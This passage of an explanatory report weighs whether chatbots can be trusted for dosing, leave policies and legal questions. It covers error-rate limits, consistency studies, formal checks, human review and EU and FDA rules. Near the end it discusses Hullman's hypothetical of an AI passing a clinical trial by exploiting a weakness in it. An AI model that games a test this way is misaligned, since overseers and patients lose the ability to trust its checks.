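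Some translations of theorems into logic are harder to check. Xena reports that OpenAI released Lean code with about 290 theorems in October 2026, and that in around 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not said that it did, but a reader could easily assume so. The company Axiom formalized the classification of finite simple groups. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all of them carefully.

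### Why a guideline or contract is harder

Xena suggests the best evidence that Axiom stated the theorem correctly is that Axiom's code could prove it. A slip in a definition would probably have made the theorem false, and then no proof would exist. This check doesn't work for rules that people make up. A mistranslation such as "Staff with 12 or more months' service may take leave" produces a different policy rather than a false statement, so a solver can reason about it without exposing the error.

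Contracts and treatment guidelines also differ from mathematics in how much of the work a computer can check. The Riemann hypothesis is short to state, but a proof would probably be enormous, and a computer could check that proof. A contract or treatment guideline is nearly all statement, with little to prove. Amazon's system turned one long document into 1,467 rules, but a proof that one employee may take leave needs only a few of them. If each rule had a 99 percent chance of being faithful to the document, about 15 would still be wrong, and no proof would reveal which.

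The terms also lack tested definitions. If a guideline advises a lower dose for "frail" patients, no established theorem about frailty can confirm that the variable for it means what the guideline's writers meant. Mathematicians can check the statement of the Riemann hypothesis once, before anyone proves it, but each patient's details and each new answer need their own translation, usually done by a language model without an expert checking it.

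Hall and Eiers add that requirements are often ambiguous, unlike theorems, which are unambiguous by construction. Xena's version of Fermat's theorem shows that mathematicians can also leave something unsaid, but they agree that the theorem is about positive numbers. There may be no such agreement about the leave rule. "Ends within six months" could count from the request or from the first day of leave, and two managers might disagree in good faith. The employer can rewrite the rule to fix this. A hospital that follows a national guideline, or a tenant with a signed lease, can't change the wording, so someone still has to choose a reading.

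## Deciding whether to rely on a model in high-stakes work

A hospital, an employer or a law firm that is considering a chatbot can make the decision in five steps:

1. Name the harm that a wrong answer would do.
2. Find out whether there is a written standard to check answers against.
3. Set the error rate that the people affected could tolerate.
4. Choose the tests and checks, and measure how well they work on the questions users will ask.
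5. Decide what happens to answers that fail.

A team that starts with the fourth step may end up measuring whatever its software makes easy to measure.

### Naming the harm

In an August 2026 discussion paper, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, proposed a way to grade the risk of generative AI. According to the law firm Covington (2026), the grade depends on how far a tool steers its user towards an action or acts by itself, and on the consequences of relying on a wrong output. A chatbot that orders a drug would therefore be graded as riskier than one that only states the dose, even if both use the same model.

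Who reads the answer also matters. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that tools for patients may need stricter controls than tools for clinicians, because patients are less able to recognise an error. For example, a pharmacist would spot the error in an answer that says an adult may take 12 paracetamol tablets a day, but many patients would not.

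Inconsistency can be harmful in itself. *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the example of a bank whose chatbot makes different disclosures depending on how a customer phrases the question. The bank could break its compliance rules even if everything the chatbot said was true.

Courts and benefits offices need consistency regardless of what it indicates about accuracy, because people with the same case should get the same decision. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) describes the case of James Shull, a Virginia judge who decided a child custody question by tossing a coin. The state's supreme court removed him from the bench. The toss may have led to the right decision, but it could have gone the other way for another family with the same case.

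### Looking for a written standard

A checker can compare an answer with the paracetamol limit, the leave policy or the tacrolimus protocol, but many legal questions have no such standard. *Caveat Lector* (2024), an article about language models in legal practice, says that identical questions should get identical answers, but also that several answers may be viable if the law allows several approaches.

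Without a standard for correct answers, a tester can measure how often a model disagrees with itself or with a particular expert, but not how often it is wrong. The organisation can set its own standard, as a hospital does when it adopts a dosing protocol, or leave the decision to a person.

### Setting the tolerated error rate

Let B be the benefit of a right answer and C the harm of a wrong one, both compared with giving no answer. If a share e of the answers are wrong, using the model does more good than harm when

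(1 − e)B > eC, or C/B < (1 − e)/e

If a model is wrong 5 percent of the time, relying on it does more good than harm on average only if a wrong answer does less than 19 times as much harm as a right answer does good. At an error rate of 1 percent, the limit is 99 times. If a wrong dose did 1,000 times as much harm as a right one did good, the error rate would have to be below about 0.1 percent.

Going without an answer is rarely harmless either. Staff who can't ask the chatbot may guess, search the web or interrupt a busy colleague, and a fair comparison includes the resulting mistakes. The error limit should also hold for each group at risk, because a low average error rate could hide a high one for adults who weigh 40 kg or less.

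Verifying that a model meets a strict limit on its error rate requires a lot of testing. A model with an error rate of 1 percent would get 299 independent questions right about 5 percent of the time. A tester therefore needs about 300 answers without a mistake to conclude, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate is below 1 percent. She needs about 3,000 to conclude that it is below 0.1 percent.

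### Evidence from medicine

In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether the way a patient phrases a question changes what a model says about the same evidence. They built 6,614 pairs of questions from reviews of clinical trials. Each pair had a positive question, such as "Does X work for Y?", and a negative one, such as "Does X not work for Y?" Some questions mentioned a friend's experience or a doctor's opinion. Eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were given the trial summaries and answered the questions.

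Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then labeled each answer by whether it implied that the treatment raised the medical outcome, lowered it, made no difference to it, or had an uncertain effect. Two answers agreed if they got the same label. As a baseline, the researchers asked each model the positive question twice.

| Questions | Agreement when the positive question was repeated (%) | Agreement between positive and negative versions (%) | Gap (points) |
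|---|---|---|---|
| All technical questions | 76.2 | 72.0 | 4.2 |
| Single questions | 75.4 | 72.4 | 3.0 |
| Conversations of four turns | 78.4 | 70.7 | 7.7 |
| Questions in plain language | 75.5 | 71.9 | 3.6 |

The framing effect is real but small. The models gave conflicting readings of the evidence almost a quarter of the time when they answered the same question twice with identical wording, so most of the disagreement did not come from framing. Training hospital staff to ask neutral questions would remove only the smaller part of the disagreement.

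The gap was usually wider by the last turn of a conversation than at the start. In that turn, the simulated patient thanked the model and said they had decided to use the treatment "as you recommended" or to avoid it "as you discouraged it". Plain language made no significant difference, although the researchers had expected it to.

Some of the measured disagreement may come from the judge. "Uncertain" and "higher" can both be reasonable descriptions of weak evidence, and experts did not label the answers. Even so, comparing conclusions revealed an effect that a tester relying on embedding similarity would have missed, because the similarity of paired answers differed by at most 0.03 between the two conditions.

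Yun and colleagues chose the right documents for the models in advance. A product that has to find its own documents could do worse, because a negative question may retrieve different ones. The rewording test by Alkaeed and colleagues used exam questions, and neither study observed patients using a real product. Yun and colleagues cite a randomized trial by Bean and colleagues (2026) that comes closer. It found that models perform worse when members of the public use them, probably because people's questions are vague or incomplete.

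### Evidence from law

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme drew legal questions from 500 US federal appeals court decisions in which one judge had dissented. They used OpenAI's o1 to condense each case to three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, and to change the names. They then asked three models from 2024 who should win, putting each question to each model 20 times at temperature zero.

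| Model | Questions on which it backed both sides (%) | Agreement with the court (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.6 | 52.9 |
| GPT-4o | 43.0 | 53.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.4 | 46.4 |

A question counted as unstable if even one of 20 runs disagreed with the rest. If a model favours the other side in one run out of 20 on average, 20 runs will produce conflicting answers 64 percent of the time, but a lawyer who asks twice will get them less than 10 percent of the time. The rates are therefore a poor estimate of how often a lawyer would notice a conflict, though they show how many decisions depended on chance.

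Claude was by far the most stable model, but it agreed with the courts only slightly more often than chance. This is a mild criticism, because the judges had also disagreed among themselves.

A legal expert also read pairs of answers in which a model had reached opposite conclusions, and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The model had only weighed the arguments differently. This is a problem for firms that rely on human review, because a lawyer who sees only one of those answers would find nothing to correct.

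The models in that study are now very old, but later work has found similar problems:

- *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) tested leading closed and open models on hard questions from real cases. All of them were unstable when legally irrelevant features changed, such as the order of the parties or of their arguments.
- *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) used European human rights cases and open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. Rewording the question changed 13.8 to 23.3 percent of a model's verdicts. The percentages fit samples of about 30 cases, so one case moves a rate by more than 3 points.
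- *Prompting from the bench* (2025) concerns a narrower task, judging the ordinary meaning of legal language, and concludes that large-scale pretraining does not prepare models for it.

*Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) shows how a consistency test can make a model seem more reliable than it is. Qwen-3.5-9B, a small open model, labeled 30 items in contracts under four configurations, receiving each request three times in each. Its answers never varied within a configuration, so a tester who only repeated the request would have recorded perfect consistency. Across all four configurations, it gave the same answer to 20 of the 30 items, and four of those answers were wrong. Its accuracy ranged from 67 to 83 percent, depending on the configuration.

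Overall scores can also mislead a firm with a particular specialty. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) counts a legal research answer as a pass only if it meets every criterion, though an answer that misses one may still be useful. Averaged over the models, 44.2 percent of answers passed in health law but only 14.9 percent in family law, where the best model's pass rate was 24.4 percent. A family lawyer should therefore not rely on a score from health law. Pass rates were also lower on questions that required reconciling several or conflicting authorities, at 20.4 percent compared with 29.9 percent for the rest.

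### Choosing the checks: an invented case

Suppose an employer's chatbot answers 10,000 questions about leave and benefits, and 500 of the answers (5 percent) are wrong. A filter runs each question through the chatbot several times and withholds the answer if the results conflict. It withholds 12 percent of all answers, including 60 percent of the wrong ones.

The filter withholds 1,200 answers, of which 300 are wrong and 900 are right. It releases 8,800, including 200 errors, so the error rate among released answers falls from 5 to 2.3 percent. These figures are realistic for some tasks. In the tests by Arana and colleagues, five samples disagreed on 60 percent of wrong final answers and 9 percent of right ones. At those rates, a filter applied to 500 wrong and 9,500 right answers would withhold just under 12 percent of them.

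The 200 remaining errors are consistent ones, so asking again won't reveal them. A formal check might, because it compares the answer with the written policy. Four assumptions are needed to estimate its effect:

- The check covers a third of the questions, because the rest involve judgment or rules that nobody has formalized.
- The remaining errors are spread evenly, so a third of them are in the covered questions.
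- The check catches 90 percent of the errors it covers.
- It also withholds 10 percent of the right answers it covers.

The check then covers 2,933 of the released answers, about 67 of which are wrong. It catches 60 of those errors but also withholds 287 correct answers. That leaves 140 errors in the 8,453 answers still released, or 1.7 percent.

The check is limited mainly by how many questions it covers. Even a perfect check would leave the 133 errors in the questions it does not cover, for an error rate of 1.5 percent. A checker as strict as Amazon's was in its main test would leave about 134 errors, but it would withhold so many right answers that the error rate among the remaining answers would be 2.1 percent, barely better than with the filter alone.

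A human reviewer could also read either every answer or only the 1,547 that the two automatic checks withheld. We assume that she takes three minutes per answer, corrects 80 percent of the wrong ones, and never makes a right one wrong.

| Arrangement | Questions answered | Wrong answers that reach users | Error rate (%) | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 10,000 | 500 | 5.0 | 0 |
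| Consistency filter | 8,800 | 200 | 2.3 | 0 |
| Filter and formal check | 8,453 | 140 | 1.7 | 0 |
| Filter and formal check, with a reviewer for withheld answers | 10,000 | 212 | 2.1 | 77 |
| Reviewer reads every answer | 10,000 | 100 | 1.0 | 500 |

Reading every answer leaves the fewest errors but takes more than six times as long as reading only the withheld ones. This comparison assumes that the reviewer is equally alert in both jobs, but her attention may drift when she reads everything, because 19 in 20 answers are right. Among the withheld answers, almost one in four is wrong. If she caught fewer than 58 percent of the errors when reading everything, but still caught 80 percent of those in the withheld answers, reading only the withheld answers would leave fewer errors.

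The 80 percent is an assumption. An employer should measure its own reviewers by slipping known errors into the answers they check, and it should measure the filter too. In a test of 1,000 answers, only about 50 would be wrong. If the filter caught 30 of them, its true catch rate could plausibly be from 45 to 74 percent, so about 130 to 275 of the 500 errors would get past it.

By the earlier formula, the filter alone is good enough if a wrong answer does less than 43 times as much harm as a right one does good. The limit rises to 59 with the formal check and to 99 with full review. The filter alone is probably enough for most questions about leave, but even full review may not be enough for questions about doses.

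### Handling answers that fail

The right response to a failed answer depends on why it failed. If the formal check shows that the answer does not follow, the chatbot can ask for the missing fact, such as the type of contract. If the answer contradicts the policy, the user shouldn't see it. If the facts conflict with the rules, the person who maintains the policy should check the formal rules, which may be wrong. When repeated answers conflict, the question should go to a person, ideally with all the versions, because each may look sound when read alone, as Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's expert review shows.

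Letting the model retry until an answer passes a check is risky. If the check passes 10 percent of wrong answers and the model makes three independent wrong attempts, there is a 27 percent chance that at least one will pass. Retries are safer when the model has received new information, such as an employee's contract type.

The chatbot should also tell the user that it has withheld an answer and say who can help. In the invented case, three-quarters of the answers the filter withholds are right, so silence would leave hundreds of employees without information they could have used.

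### What the law requires, and what is only advice

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is the most direct legal rule on consistency (European Commission, *Article 15*). It requires "high-risk" systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". Providers must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured its accuracy. Systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise from interaction with people.

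The EU AI Act's duty to perform consistently requires less than semantic consistency. A system that scores 90 percent every month performs consistently even if it gets different questions wrong each time. The clause on inconsistencies might cover a chatbot that contradicts itself when a user rewords a question, but the article does not mention rewording or set a maximum rate of inconsistency. Under *Recital 74* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), the appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity depends on the system's intended purpose. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions.

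None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets two starting dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples of high-risk uses such as software that sorts job applications or scores people for credit.
- 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products under Annex I.

A system on the market before its compliance date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

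One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late. A provider that follows an official "harmonised" standard is presumed to comply with the law. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have now published one standard, on quality management, and are still developing the rest.

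In the United States, the relevant FDA documents are advisory. The agency's draft guidance on AI in medical devices mentions repeatability and reproducibility studies as a way to quantify the uncertainty of a device's output, according to Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*. Repeatability usually means getting the same result under the same conditions, and reproducibility means getting it under changed conditions, such as a different operator or site. Asking a chatbot the same question twice tests repeatability, but neither term clearly covers rewording the question.

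The FDA's draft *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* is labeled "nonbinding" and "Not for Implementation". MedTech Dive reported in April 2026 that the agency was still reviewing comments on it. The August discussion paper on generative AI is at an even earlier stage. According to RAPS's *GenAI*, the paper had drawn more than 500 comments, which offered competing advice.

| Text | What it says about consistency | Status in December 2026 |
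|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | High-risk systems must perform consistently and resist inconsistencies | Binding law, but applies only from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| FDA draft guidance on AI devices | Repeatability and reproducibility studies can help quantify uncertainty | Advice, still a draft |
| FDA discussion paper on generative AI | Risk grows with a tool's autonomy and the consequences of a wrong output | Consultation |

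An organisation can still be liable under ordinary law in the meantime, as Air Canada was for its chatbot's invented refund policy.

### Which safeguard for which task

When the rules are strict and the consequences serious, Kong and colleagues want a formal check of every answer before it reaches the user. Reliabilists would accept a model with a good enough track record. Others insist that a person must take responsibility. Each of these positions is right about some tasks.

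For the tablet limit, a measured record can be enough to justify relying on a model, because testers know the right answer and can try hundreds of wordings. The record has to cover lighter adults and the phrases that patients use. Comparing the model's answer with the NHS limit would take little work and catch some of the remaining errors, and it doesn't require a theorem prover.

A formal check is most valuable when a system applies written rules and acts on the result without human review. If software approves or refuses leave by itself, a contradiction with the policy directly harms an employee, so the employer can reasonably require the check before using the software. A measured track record may be enough if a chatbot only explains the policy and a manager decides. In both cases, someone has to confirm that the formal rules match the written ones.

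Experts may recommend a range of antibiotic doses for a patient with failing kidneys, and the patient's condition may not resemble any test case. A protocol can rule out dangerous doses, but a clinician has to choose within the range. A close legal appeal leaves even more to judgment. A program could check whether a conclusion follows from stated premises, but the judges disagree about how much weight the arguments deserve. Greater consistency would make the model fairer between similar cases, but it wouldn't show that the model weighed the arguments correctly.

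Human responsibility can mean that a reviewer catches a system's errors, or that a person or institution is answerable for what the system does. The invented case measures only the first, and a better filter could replace a reviewer who catches few errors. Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, argues that science needs the second kind of responsibility.

Hullman (2026), in *Verification Is Not Knowledge*, discusses a thought experiment by the mathematician Terence Tao. An AI produces a cancer treatment that has a formal certificate of correctness and has passed a large clinical trial, but no human understands how the AI found it. Critics replied that a patient with advanced cancer would obviously take it. Hullman thinks people who value understanding lose this argument if they present understanding as a pleasant state of mind, separate from the cure. In her view,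 the real concern is what happens when something goes wrong. The AI might have passed the trial by exploiting a weakness in it, and when a scientific paper's authors can't explain its claims, there is nobody to consult if those claims fail.

She traces the opposing view to a "value-free ideal", the idea that we should judge a scientific claim only by its evidence and method, not by who makes it or what is at stake. Mathematics makes this ideal look attractive because a computer can check a proof without anyone understanding it.

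The critics are right that a patient with no better option should take a treatment that passed a good trial. Doctors have long used drugs without understanding how they work. A defender of reliability could add that a weakness in the trial is a flaw in the evidence, which calls for a better trial. But someone has to notice the weakness, because a certificate that covers only what its designers thought to test won't reveal it. Hullman's argument therefore supports having someone who knows what the checks depend on and can respond when an answer is challenged. It does not show that a person must understand every answer before anyone acts on it.

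In the leave policy example, if the employer raises the minimum service requirement and nobody updates the formal rules, an employee may book a holiday based on a wrong answer that passed every check. Someone has to be able to find out which version of the rules the checker used, take the chatbot offline, trace the other employees who received the same advice, and decide what the company owes them.
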